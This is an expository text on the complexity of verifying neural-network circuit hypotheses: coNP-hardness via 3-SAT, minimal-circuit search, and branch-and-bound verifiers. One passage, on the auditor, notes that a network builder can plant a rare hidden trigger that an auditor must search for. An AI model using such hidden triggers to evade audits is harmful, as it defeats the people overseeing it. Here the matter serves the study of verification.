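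If a claim holds for all inputs in a domain, it also holds for any subset of that domain, and a counterexample in the domain also refutes the claim for any larger domain containing it. This is useful when the real domain is awkward to describe. For example, pixels in digital images have only 256 brightness levels, so a verifier can check the whole box of continuous values instead, and a proof for the box covers the digital images inside it. But a counterexample from the box might fall between two brightness levels, in which case it doesn't refute the claim about digital images.

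A guarantee can also range over something other than inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a provable guarantee that an algorithm will return the same circuit after any limited number of edits to the dataset it uses to find that circuit. A circuit with this guarantee could still be unfaithful to the network on some input.

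## Whether checking a circuit is as hard as verifying the network

The siamese encoding turns a faithfulness claim into an ordinary verification query, so a program that verifies ReLU networks can also check circuits. Checking a circuit is therefore no harder than verification. In the worst case it is also no easier, even though the network and the circuit share weights. Deciding whether a given circuit is faithful on a domain is coNP-complete, as is deciding whether a network is free of counterexamples. Here the circuit, the patch values, the domain Z and the tolerance δ are all fixed in advance.

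### Why a false claim has a short refutation

Membership in coNP requires a short certificate for every "no" answer. Here, "no" means that the circuit and the network differ by more than δ on some input. As in ordinary verification, the certificate can be an activation pattern, in this case for the siamese network. A linear program can then find the largest difference between the two branches among inputs with that pattern, and the circuit is unfaithful if this difference exceeds δ.

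Maximising the difference also handles the strict inequality in "more than δ", which a linear program can't express directly. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) handles strict inequalities with the same kind of extra variable that discontinuous activation functions required.

The certificate also records which alternative holds if there are several, for example which output differs too much or which of many small boxes in Z contains the input. Euclidean distance between the two lists of outputs, which the definition by Hadad and colleagues also allows, needs a different certificate, because linear inequalities can't describe the curved set of unwanted outputs. On a bounded domain made of boxes, the certificate can be a corner of the set of inputs that share a pattern. The distance is a convex function of the input on this set, so it is largest at a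 corner, and corners have coordinates with few digits. (This case is derived here.)

The same reasoning applies to swaps of internal values and to patches that the network can reach, because encoding them only adds more copies of the network.

### Hiding a formula behind one unit

The lower bound is derived here and not taken from a paper. It reuses the network y(x) built earlier from a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses. On the box [0,1]ⁿ, y reaches n/2 if the formula is satisfiable and stays at or below n/2 − 1 if it is not, provided that each clause contains three different variables. Now define

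t(x) = max(0, y(x) − n/2 + 1)

G(x) = h(x) + t(x),

where h is a single ReLU such as max(0, x₀ − x₃). The hypothesis is that h alone explains G under zero-patching. The circuit then outputs h(x), so its error is exactly t(x).

If the formula is unsatisfiable, y(x) − n/2 + 1 is never above 0 on the box, so t is always 0 and the hypothesis is exactly right on every input. If the formula is satisfiable, y equals n/2 at the corner given by a satisfying assignment, so t is 1 there and the hypothesis is wrong by 1. Therefore, for any δ with 0 ≤ δ < 1, the circuit is faithful exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A fast program for checking circuits would also decide unsatisfiability fast, and unsatisfiability is coNP-complete.

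G is an ordinary ReLU network with two hidden layers. The first contains h and the 2n + m units of y. The second contains t and a relay unit that passes h on unchanged, since max(0, h) = h. The circuit consists of h and the relay unit, so it has two of G's 2n + m + 3 hidden units.

For the four-variable formula used before,

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃),

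n/2 is 2 and the network is G(x) = max(0, x₀ − x₃) + max(0, y(x) − 1), with 14 hidden units.

| Input | h, the circuit's output | y | t, the error | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2) | 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A researcher who had tested only the first three inputs would have seen a perfect match. But (0, 1, 1, 0) refutes the hypothesis, as do the other nine corners that satisfy the formula. If we start instead from the eight clauses on three variables, y never exceeds ½, which is n/2 − 1, so the unit t never fires and G equals h on the whole box.

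The inputs that refute a false hypothesis can be very rare. t is positive only if the nearest corner satisfies the formula and the coordinates' distances from that corner add up to less than 1. With n variables, the inputs that meet the second condition for a given corner fill 1/n! of the box. With 20 variables and one satisfying assignment, t is positive on at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the box.

Other patching schemes give the same result. Mean-patching over a dataset on which t is always 0 is the same as zero-patching here, because the other units outside the circuit affect the output only through t. If patches are limited to activations that the network can reach, we can use (½, …, ½) as the only reference input. Both h and t are 0 at that input, so patching from an input z adds t(z) to the output. The circuit is therefore patching-robust exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

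### Looser tolerances and smaller circuits

A generous tolerance does not make the check easier in the worst case, because we can multiply t by any number W when adding it to the output. The largest error is then W if the formula is satisfiable and still 0 if it is not. For a tolerance of 100, W = 101 is enough. Measuring the error relative to the range of the network's output doesn't help either. If W is large, the error at a satisfying corner is almost as large as the range, since h never exceeds 1.

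In experiments, by contrast, tolerance clearly affects how long proofs take. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) compared pairs of collision-avoidance networks in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, and proofs took longer at tighter tolerances. At tolerances of 0.05 or less, a competing solver based on mixed-integer programming ran out of time on three of the four pairs.

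A small circuit doesn't make the check easier either. In the example, h is easy to understand, but we must also show that the *other* units never matter, and a smaller circuit leaves more of them to check. In the extreme case, the circuit is empty. If we drop h from G, the network outputs t and the empty circuit outputs 0, so checking that the circuit is faithful within δ means checking that the network's output never exceeds δ, which is a standard verification query.

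The opposite extreme, a circuit that leaves out only one unit, can be just as hard. Add an input v between 0 and 1 and a unit a = max(0, v), and replace the 1 in the definition of t by a:

t(x, v) = max(0, y(x) − n/2 + a).

Let the circuit contain every unit except a, which is set to 0. The circuit's version of t is then always 0, because y never exceeds n/2. In the full network, t reaches 1 if the formula is satisfiable (at a satisfying corner with v = 1) and is always 0 otherwise. So checking even the claim that a single unit doesn't matter is coNP-complete. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, proves a parallel result about removing inputs from a compact program that scores several actions from a list of true/false inputs. Checking whether one input can be removed without ever changing which actions score best is coNP-complete, even with only two actions.

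Depth matters only for exact claims. In a network with one hidden layer, the circuit's units take only the network's inputs, so patching the other units doesn't affect them. The error is then the combined contribution of the units outside the circuit minus that of their patches. Each of these units bends the graph of the error along one hyperplane, and only units that share a hyperplane can cancel each other's bends. A program can therefore check in polynomial time whether the error is exactly 0 on a box of inputs. It groups the units by hyperplane, confirms that the bends cancel in every group whose hyperplane crosses the box, and checks that the remaining linear function is 0.

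With a positive tolerance the problem is hard even for one hidden layer. Let the network be h + y − k for a constant k, which comes from a unit outside the circuit that always outputs 1. The error of the circuit h is then |y − k|. On the box, y is never below −m. If we choose k and δ so that k − δ = −m and k + δ = n/2 − ½, the error exceeds δ exactly when y exceeds n/2 − ½, which happens only if the formula is satisfiable. For the four-variable formula this gives k = −0.75 and δ = 2.25. (The results for one hidden layer are derived here, as are those on empty and nearly complete circuits.)

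### Equivalence of two networks

Engineers face a closely related question when they compress a network and want to know whether the smaller version still behaves like the original. Two networks are ε-equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by less than ε on every input in the set. Teuber and colleagues proved in 2021 that finding a violation is NP-complete, and hence that proving ε-equivalence is coNP-complete.

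A circuit with fixed patches is itself a ReLU network, so checking a circuit means comparing a particular kind of pair. That alone wouldn't make the check hard, because a special case can be easier than the general problem. But the pair in their proof happens to be of this kind. They start from a verification problem for a network N. For each linear constraint c·u ≤ b on the inputs or outputs, a ReLU computes max(0, c·u − b + ε), which is above ε exactly when the constraint fails. Further ReLUs compute the largest of these values, d. The two networks to be compared are N(x) and

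N(x) + max(0, 2ε − d).

If x satisfies every constraint, d is at most ε and the added term is at least ε. If x breaks a constraint, the added term is below ε. The networks therefore differ by ε or more on exactly the inputs that solve the verification problem.

Zero-patching the unit that computes the added term turns the second network into the first, so the first is a circuit of the second. G has the same shape, a known function plus one ReLU that fires on solutions. The difference is that the added term in the 2021 proof fades gradually as an input moves away from the solutions, so it can be just below ε on an input that barely breaks a constraint. In G the largest error is either 0 or 1, with nothing in between. The reduction therefore works for a whole range of tolerances, whether the definition demands an error "less than" or "at most" δ. (This comparison is derived here.)

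The 2021 proof that violations have short certificates used the violating input as the certificate, so it had the same gap as the original argument by Katz and colleagues. In a 2024 paper, Teuber and colleagues point this out and close the gap with an activation pattern.

For classifiers, people often care only about the winning class. That paper proves that deciding whether two networks choose the same class on every input is also coNP-complete. The same holds for circuits, by an argument again derived here, which uses a network with two scores, a constant ½ and t(x). With t patched to 0, the first class always wins. In the full network, the second class wins on some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

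### Refuting and confirming a hypothesis

A researcher can refute a circuit hypothesis by publishing a single input on which the circuit and the network disagree. Anyone can check this by running both on that input, regardless of how long the search took or whether they trust the program that found it.

In general, a hypothesis cannot be confirmed as easily as it can be refuted. If every faithful circuit had a short, quickly checkable proof, then G would give such a proof for every unsatisfiable formula. The earlier limit on proofs that a network is safe therefore applies to circuits too. Unless NP equals coNP, no polynomial bound on proof length holds for every true hypothesis.

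Many true hypotheses have short proofs. On a small region where no unit of the siamese network changes state, one linear program is enough. If a formula contains all eight clauses on three of its variables, those clauses are enough to prove that G equals h, however many others the formula has. The theorem also doesn't show that any particular hypothesis is unprovable. Each true hypothesis about a ReLU network on a box has a finite proof, which consists of a refutation for every activation pattern. "Polynomial length" is meaningful only for a family of networks of growing size.

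A counterexample can be hard to find even when it is easy to check. Teuber and colleagues (2021) tested their tool on nine pairs of networks, with 100 regions per pair, each centred on an input where the two outputs were already known to disagree. With a limit of two minutes per region, the tool found a counterexample in 890 of the 900 regions, averaging under 3 seconds per success. The solver based on mixed-integer programming found one in 305, although running both networks on the centre of each region would have produced one every time. On regions of the same sizes where the networks were equivalent, the tool took between 13 and 707 seconds to prove equivalence. It was thus faster at refuting equivalence than at confirming it, but the regions were chosen in a way that made refuting easy.

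### What the theorem implies for a trained network

We attached a formula to G on purpose, and there is no evidence that training produces anything similar. Sälzer and Lange reply to this sort of objection that practical networks easily meet the requirements for hardness, such as a hidden layer of ReLUs and weights that include a negative value, zero and a positive value. Their reply shows that a trained network's architecture doesn't place it in an easy class, but not that training ever produces the hard networks with that architecture.

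The construction is more relevant if the network comes from someone who might want to deceive the auditor. G behaves like h almost everywhere and deviates on inputs that may be extremely rare, as a network with a hidden trigger would. The builder can choose an assignment first and then write clauses that the assignment satisfies, so the builder knows the trigger while the auditor has to search for it. The difficulty of that search depends on the formula, and some formulas made this way are easy to solve.

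Another objection is that a researcher usually has one trained network, whereas the theorem is about an infinite family. Strictly speaking, coNP-completeness does not apply to one circuit hypothesis about one network, because the right answer is either "faithful" or "not faithful", and a program that prints that answer without looking at the network is both correct and fast. The theorem constrains methods that are meant to work for every network.

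Stronger assumptions don't give a running time for a particular network either. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, the time needed to check circuits grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs in the worst case. This follows from G, because the hypothesis also implies exponential time for formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to their number of variables. But exponential growth can have any base above 1. With a base of 1.0001, 300 ReLUs would multiply the time by only 1.03, while 100,000 ReLUs would multiply it by about 22,000. A researcher therefore can't use this result to determine whether checking a circuit in a network with 300 ReLUs is feasible. Hadad and colleagues certified circuits in small image classifiers, but they acknowledge that current verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

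3-SAT is NP-complete, yet solvers handle many large formulas from practical applications, which is a fair reason not to give up on checking circuits. Solvers succeed when the instances have structure they can exploit, so their success on circuit checks would depend on whether those checks have such structure too.

Differential verification uses one kind of structure, the similarity between the two branches. It bounds the difference between corresponding units layer by layer, instead of bounding each branch separately and subtracting at the end. The tool in the 2024 paper by Teuber and colleagues does this. On pruned networks for classifying particle jets at CERN, its median speed was more than 300 times that of α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. This is encouraging for checking circuits, because a zero-patched circuit is a kind of pruned network.

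However, the advantage shrinks as the two networks' weights move further apart. In the 2021 comparison, an earlier differential tool quickly proved equivalence when rounding had changed the weights by about 0.0001 on average. When retraining had changed them by about 0.48 on average, the tool was much slower and timed out at the tighter tolerances. Zero-patching a unit has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to 0, so a circuit that keeps a few units out of thousands differs greatly from the full network. These methods may therefore help little in comparing the two, though this is an inference from results on other pairs of networks, since neither paper tested circuits. The 2024 paper also finds that tracking differences does not help to prove that two networks always choose the same class.

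### Realistic inputs

The corner that refutes a hypothesis about G may be an input that would never occur in practice. A researcher who cares about photographs could object that the hypothesis was never meant to cover the whole box, and that a smaller domain should be easier to check.

For a fixed network, small boxes around typical data points do become easy once they are small enough. But no single radius is small enough for all networks. We can shift and stretch the inputs of G so that a box of any chosen size around any chosen point takes the place of [0,1]ⁿ. The weights grow as the box shrinks, by a factor of 1,000 for a box whose sides are 0.001 long, and the check is as hard as before. (This is derived here, but it agrees with the earlier result of Froese and colleagues that verification is hard on every region that contains a ball.)

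Small balls are also a poor description of realistic inputs. A better description would include all plausible photographs and exclude noise. Researchers usually get one by training a second model as a detector. A circuit then has to match the network on every input that the detector accepts, so a verifier must analyse the detector as well as the network.

In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) study how detectors that filter out unrealistic inputs affect explanations of single predictions. One such explanation is a set of input features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. For a decision tree, a program can find a set from which no single feature can be dropped in polynomial time. But the set must guarantee the prediction even for absurd inputs, such as an image of a digit that contains part of a cat. If a neural network serves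 as the detector and filters these out, finding the set becomes NP-hard, although the tree has not changed. Amir and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of explanations, the difficulty of explaining a model together with its detector is dominated by the difficulty of explaining the detector.

An example derived here shows that the same thing can happen with circuits. The network h(x) + max(0, v) has only two units, where v is an extra input between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that h alone explains it. This is false on the whole box, because the error at v = 1 is 1. Now suppose a detector accepts an input only if v ≤ t(x), with t defined as in G. Inputs with v = 0 always pass. If the formula is unsatisfiable, t is always 0, so no other inputs pass and the hypothesis is exactly true on the accepted inputs. If the formula is satisfiable, a satisfying corner with v = 1 passes, and the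 error there is 1. Checking a hypothesis about two units is therefore coNP-hard, and all the difficulty comes from the detector.

So restricting a hypothesis to realistic inputs can make the check harder as well as easier. These results are about worst-case detectors, and the theorems by Amir and colleagues concern explanations of single predictions rather than circuits, so they don't establish how much a detector trained on photographs would slow down a verifier. Such a detector also only approximates the intended set of inputs, so a proof might not cover realistic photographs that the detector wrongly rejects.

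The answer can also depend on which inputs the check covers. Simas examines a digit classifier that reads an image as sixteen blocks, each with four possible values, and asks how many blocks are needed to determine every prediction. Eleven blocks are enough for 510 held-out images, but fifteen are needed for all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs. Simas could check all possible inputs without going through them one by one because the classifier is built from decision trees. It divides the inputs into boxes with one prediction each. A set of blocks fails to determine every prediction exactly when two boxes with different predictions overlap on all the blocks in the set, so a program only has to compare pairs of boxes. The same comparison may be infeasible for a ReLU network, which can have exponentially many linear regions.

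## Finding the smallest faithful circuit

Before researchers can check whether a circuit is faithful, they usually have to find one. They want it to be small, since the whole network is also a faithful circuit but explains nothing. They therefore ask whether some circuit with at most k components agrees with the network on every input.

This question combines "there is a circuit" with "for every input", and neither kind of certificate used so far is enough. The circuit itself is a short certificate for a "yes", but checking that it is faithful on every input is coNP-complete. A single input isn't enough to certify a "no", because it might rule out one circuit, but a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ of them.

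Problems of this form belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma two p"). A problem is in Σ₂ᵖ if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program could check quickly if each call to a solver for NP problems counted as one step. Here the program would use the solver to look for an input on which the circuit and the network disagree, and accept the circuit if there is none. Σ₂ᵖ contains both NP and coNP, and most theorists believe it is larger than either.

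### Choosing a circuit for one input

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) treats the two parts of the question separately. It studies ReLU networks whose final output is rounded to 0 or 1. A circuit is sufficient for an input if it still gives the network's output on that input when the activations of all other units are set to zero.

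It is easy to check a circuit on a single known input by running it, but deciding whether there is a sufficient circuit with at most u units is NP-complete. The proof reduces the clique problem to this one. The clique problem asks whether a graph contains k nodes that are all connected to each other. The network has an input unit, one unit per node, one unit per edge and an output unit. On the input 1, each node unit outputs 1, and an edge unit outputs 1 only if the circuit contains the units for both of its nodes. The final output is 1 only if at least as many edge units output 1 as there are edges among k fully connected nodes, which is k(k − 1)/2. A sufficient circuit with k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 units must include the input unit, the output unit and at least that many edge units. This leaves room for at most k node units, so those nodes must all be connected to each other.

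When k = 3, two graphs that each have four nodes and four edges both give networks with ten units. The first graph is a triangle with a fourth node attached to one corner. Its smallest sufficient circuit has eight units: three nodes, three edges, the input and the output. The second graph is a ring. Any three of its edges touch all four nodes, so its smallest sufficient circuit has nine units.

The difficulty lies entirely in choosing the units. The network in this proof has four layers, one input, one output and no weight above 1, and its biases and the size of the circuit depend only on k. Finding the circuit is therefore W[1]-hard even when all these quantities are small, so the exponent of the running time probably has to depend on the circuit's size. A network of 1,000 units has about 2.6 × 10²³ circuits of ten units. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time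 program can guarantee circuits arbitrarily close to the smallest size. Bounding the total number of units helps, because a network with n units has only 2ⁿ circuits to try.

### Choosing a circuit for all inputs

If the circuit must match the network on every input of 0s and 1s, the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Adolfi and colleagues prove this with formulas that are true under every assignment, such as "X or (Y and Z) or not X". This formula is still always true without its middle term, but deciding in general whether some k terms are enough is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Their network has a pair of units for each term and outputs 1 on every input, so a circuit is sufficient only if the formula made of the terms it keeps is also always true.

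The same idea works for real-valued inputs and a tolerance δ, in a version derived here. It uses the network t(x) from the hardness proof for checking circuits, built from an unsatisfiable formula so that t is 0 on the whole box. Zero-patching a penalty unit has the same effect as deleting its clause. After patching, t stays at 0 if the remaining clauses are unsatisfiable and reaches 1 if some assignment satisfies them. So if the researcher may remove only penalty units, finding the smallest faithful circuit for any δ below 1 means finding the smallest unsatisfiable subset of the clauses. Negating the formula turns this into the problem of Adolfi and colleagues, because the negation of an unsatisfiable formula is always true.

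So even a perfect verifier would not make the smallest circuit easy to find. If a program could always find it in polynomial time, not counting the time spent on calls to the verifier, then every problem in Σ₂ᵖ could be solved in polynomial time given instant answers to NP problems, which most theorists doubt.

For one input, by contrast, researchers can translate the search into a single satisfiability problem and give it to an existing solver. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this difference partly explains why circuits that match a network on a dataset often fail elsewhere. It can't be the whole explanation, because a circuit chosen to fit a few inputs may fail on others even when the search is easy.

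### Other questions about circuits

The paper covers many other queries, including which units one can delete, clamp to a fixed value or patch to change the output. In the table, Π₂ᵖ is the class of problems obtained by swapping the "yes" and "no" answers of problems in Σ₂ᵖ.

| Query | One or a few known inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most u units? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
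| Can deleting or clamping at most u units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Can patching at most u units with values from input y produce y's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Do some u units include at least one from every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Does the output survive deleting any k units from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ |
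| Which units are active on one set of inputs and not on another? | polynomial | not settled in the paper |

For deleting, clamping and patching, "all inputs" means that the change must have its effect on every input. Even for one input, the fourth query has two parts, which are finding a set of units and checking that it overlaps with *every* sufficient circuit. The fifth is manageable if the given set is small. A set of 20 units has about a million subsets to delete, and testing each one on a single input takes one run of the network.

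These results concern the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a trained network might contain many redundant circuits for the same behaviour, which would make one easier to find. But the researcher would then have several competing explanations and no obvious way to choose between them.

### Sufficient reasons

Explaining a single decision raises a similar problem. A set of input features that guarantees a decision, as in Amir and colleagues' work on detectors, is called a "sufficient reason". *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical journal system that automatically rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of everything else in it.

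For ReLU networks with true/false inputs, checking whether given features suffice to determine the output is coNP-complete, while deciding whether some set of at most k features suffices is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. For free binary decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees, checking takes polynomial time and finding a small set is NP-complete. In both cases, searching is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy than checking. The gap disappears for networks with no hidden layer, where both tasks take polynomial time, but Adolfi and colleagues show that one hidden layer is enough to make the search NP-hard.

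### Four meanings of "minimal"

Since the smallest circuit is so hard to find, researchers may have to settle for less. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four notions of minimality, from weakest to strongest. In each case the circuit must be faithful, and in addition:

- quasi-minimal: removing *some* single component breaks faithfulness
- locally minimal: removing *any* single component breaks it
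- subset-minimal: no smaller circuit inside this one is faithful
- cardinally minimal: no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components

Their example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six nodes. The output is the XOR (⊕) of the nodes, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The nodes are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, and v₆ = 0. v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs x₂ for all four input combinations.

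| Circuit | Strongest notion it meets | Why it meets no stronger one |
|---|---|---|
| all six nodes | quasi-minimal | v₆ can go |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | locally minimal | v₂ and v₃ can go together |
| v₂, v₄ | subset-minimal | v₁ alone is smaller |
| v₁ | cardinally minimal | – |

(Hadad and colleagues give v₁ to v₅ as their quasi-minimal example, but that circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output.)

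### How many checks each method needs

Adolfi and colleagues use binary search to find a quasi-minimal circuit. The components can be in any order. The circuit is faithful before any are removed and presumably unfaithful once all are, so at some point in the order, removing one more component must break faithfulness. To find such a point, the method removes the first half and checks whether the circuit is still faithful. If it is, the search continues in the second half, and otherwise in the first. With 1,000 components this takes about ten checks, but the resulting circuit may still contain hundreds of components it doesn't need.

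Greedy removal, the strategy behind ACDC, instead tries removing each component in turn and leaves it out if the circuit stays faithful. One pass over n components takes n checks. Repeating the passes until no single component can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit after at most n(n + 1)/2 checks, or 500,500 for 1,000 components.

These counts treat each check as a single step. If faithfulness means agreement on a dataset, a check takes a few runs of the network, but if it means agreement on every input in a domain, each check requires solving a coNP-complete problem. When a verifier runs out of time on one of these problems, greedy removal can keep the component being tested. The final circuit is still faithful, but it may not be minimal.

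### When greedy removal is enough

On the XOR network, greedy removal drops v₆ and then gets stuck with five nodes, whatever order it uses, even though v₁ alone is faithful. It gets stuck because adding a node can break a faithful circuit. For example, adding v₂ to v₁ makes the circuit output x₁ ⊕ x₂. Hadad and colleagues show that the same thing happens in ReLU networks with zero-patching. If two identical units cancel each other out, removing either one changes the output, but removing both does not.

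A faithfulness test is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. With a monotonic test, one greedy pass always ends in a subset-minimal circuit. To see why, suppose the final circuit C contained a smaller faithful circuit C′, and pick a component c in C but not in C′. When the pass tested c, the circuit without c still contained C′, so by monotonicity it was faithful. The pass would then have dropped c, which contradicts c being in C.

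Hadad and colleagues prove that the test is monotonic if it covers every input in Z and every patch that the network can reach from a domain Z′ containing Z, and if the reachable activations are "closed under concatenation". This means that when some units take their values from one input and other units take theirs from another, some single input can produce the whole combination. Few networks meet this condition exactly. In an ordinary layered network, the first layer's values determine the second layer's, so usually no single input can produce the first-layer values of one input and the second-layer values of another.

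To avoid this problem, we derive a test here that is monotonic for any ReLU network. It computes a range for each unit from the ranges of its inputs, starting from Z, and lets every patched value vary separately within its range. When a unit joins the circuit, the value it computes still lies in its range, so the smaller circuit was already tested against that value. But separate ranges can overstate the error, so this test may require larger circuits.

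Even a subset-minimal circuit need not be the smallest. Suppose the formula in the network t(x) has five clauses: "X", "not X", "Y or Z", "Y or not Z" and "not Y". (Clauses with fewer than three variables are fine here, as long as each variable is counted only once per clause.) If only penalty units can be removed, the test is monotonic, because adding clauses to an unsatisfiable set leaves it unsatisfiable. A greedy pass that tests "X" first drops it, since the last three clauses contradict each other. It then drops "not X" and ends with three clauses, although "X" and "not X" alone would have been enough.

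### Blocking sets

Hadad and colleagues find the smallest circuit under a monotonic test by using blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. A faithful circuit must contain at least one component from every blocking set. If it contained none from some blocking set, removing that set would leave the whole circuit in place, and by monotonicity the remaining network would be faithful. Conversely, a circuit that contains a component from every blocking set is faithful, because otherwise the components outside it would form a blocking set that it misses. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore the smallest set that overlaps with every blocking set. In the five-clause example, removing any single clause leaves a contradiction, but removing one of the first two together with one of the last three does not, which gives six blocking sets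 of two clauses each. The only pair of clauses that overlaps with all six is "X" and "not X", the smallest circuit. The algorithm collects blocking sets of one component, then two, and so on, and after each round uses a solver to find the smallest set that overlaps with all those found so far. The size of this set is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, so if the set passes the faithfulness check, it is a smallest faithful circuit. For a network with 31 components, going up to blocking sets of three can take almost 5,000 checks, and in the worst case the algorithm must go through nearly all 2³¹ subsets.

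## What solvers have proved about circuits

A greedy search for a circuit may need hundreds of faithfulness checks, and each check is a verification query. Trying every activation pattern would take far too long, so practical verifiers use branch and bound to rule out many patterns at once. They compute bounds on the output that hold across the whole input region and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

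### Branch and bound on a small circuit

The four-unit network from earlier is small enough to show each step. Its output is h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − h₄, with h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂), h₃ = max(0, x₁) and h₄ = max(0, x₁ − 0.1). The hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ explain the network on the unit square within δ = 0.1, with the other two units set to 0. In the combined network, k₁ and k₂ are the circuit's copies of h₁ and h₂. The verifier has to show that the error

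e = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − h₄ − k₁ − k₂

stays between −0.1 and 0.1.

The verifier starts by computing a range for each unit's weighted sum. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and x₁ − 0.1 lies between −0.1 and 0.9. Combining the ranges of the six units shows only that e lies between −2.9 and 3.

Next, the verifier looks for units that can't switch. The sums of h₂, k₂ and h₃ are never negative on the unit square, so the verifier can replace these units with x₂, x₂ and x₁. (It would replace a unit whose sum is never positive with 0.) This leaves three unstable units, h₁, k₁ and h₄.

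The graph of an unstable unit has a corner, and the verifier encloses it between straight lines. This step is a relaxation, because it allows some values that the unit can't produce. If the sum z ranges from l to u, with l below 0 and u above it, then max(0, z) is at least 0, at least z, and at most

u(z − l) / (u − l),

which is the line joining the two ends of the graph. For h₄, l is −0.1 and u is 0.9, so h₄ is at least x₁ − 0.1 and at most 0.9x₁. Since h₃ equals x₁, the difference h₃ − h₄ is at least 0.1x₁ and at most 0.1. It therefore lies between 0 and 0.1, and the verifier didn't need to know whether h₄ is active.

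The relaxation works less well for h₁ and k₁. Both units apply ReLU to z = x₁ − x₂, which ranges from −1 to 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 both units output 0, but the relaxation allows each any value from 0 to ½. It also treats them separately, so h₁ − k₁ could be anything from −½ to ½, although the two units always have the same output. The bounds on e are now −0.5 and 0.6, which are still too loose.

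So the verifier splits on h₁. In the case x₁ ≥ x₂, z ranges from 0 to 1, both units equal z, and they cancel. In the case x₁ ≤ x₂, both units are 0. Either way, e lies between 0 and 0.1, which proves the hypothesis. The proof takes two cases, whereas three unstable units have eight activation patterns. (This example is derived here.)

If the bounds in one case were still too loose, the verifier would split on another unstable unit. Once it has split on all of them, no relaxation remains, and a linear program gives the exact answer in each case. The method is therefore complete, but it may need 2ᵘ cases for u unstable units. An incomplete verifier skips the splitting and returns "unknown" if the first bounds are too loose. Verifiers usually also search for a counterexample by repeatedly changing an input in the direction that increases the error fastest.

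Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound program that runs on graphics processors, came first among 13 verifiers. For each unstable unit, the program uses a single lower line, αz, and adjusts the slope α between 0 and 1 to tighten the final bound. For h₄, a slope of 1 gives the upper bound of 0.1 on h₃ − h₄, while a slope of 0 gives a looser bound of 1. The β in the program's name stands for multipliers that let the constraints from earlier splits tighten the bounds within each case. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also use a mixed-integer solver.

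### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Reluplex, the 2017 solver by Katz and colleagues, starts with values that satisfy all the linear constraints but may break some of the equations y = max(0, z). It repairs these equations one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing its equation repeatedly. On the 45 collision-avoidance networks, the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished.

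The competition still uses these networks, with 186 queries and a limit of 116 seconds each. In 2026, three tools answered all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Some of that progress is due to faster hardware. The organisers' report includes a deliberately simple tool for comparison, which searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never branches. It found 38 of the counterexamples and 54 of the proofs, so about half of the queries don't need branching.

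The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 8 teams and 25 sets of queries. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets, and α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on four of the sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Queries answered |
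|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Image generators, each joined to a network that checks the image | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators are by far the largest networks in the table, but they have only five inputs, and each query restricts those to small ranges. The largest network in the whole competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 queries pose very different problems, ranging from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values.

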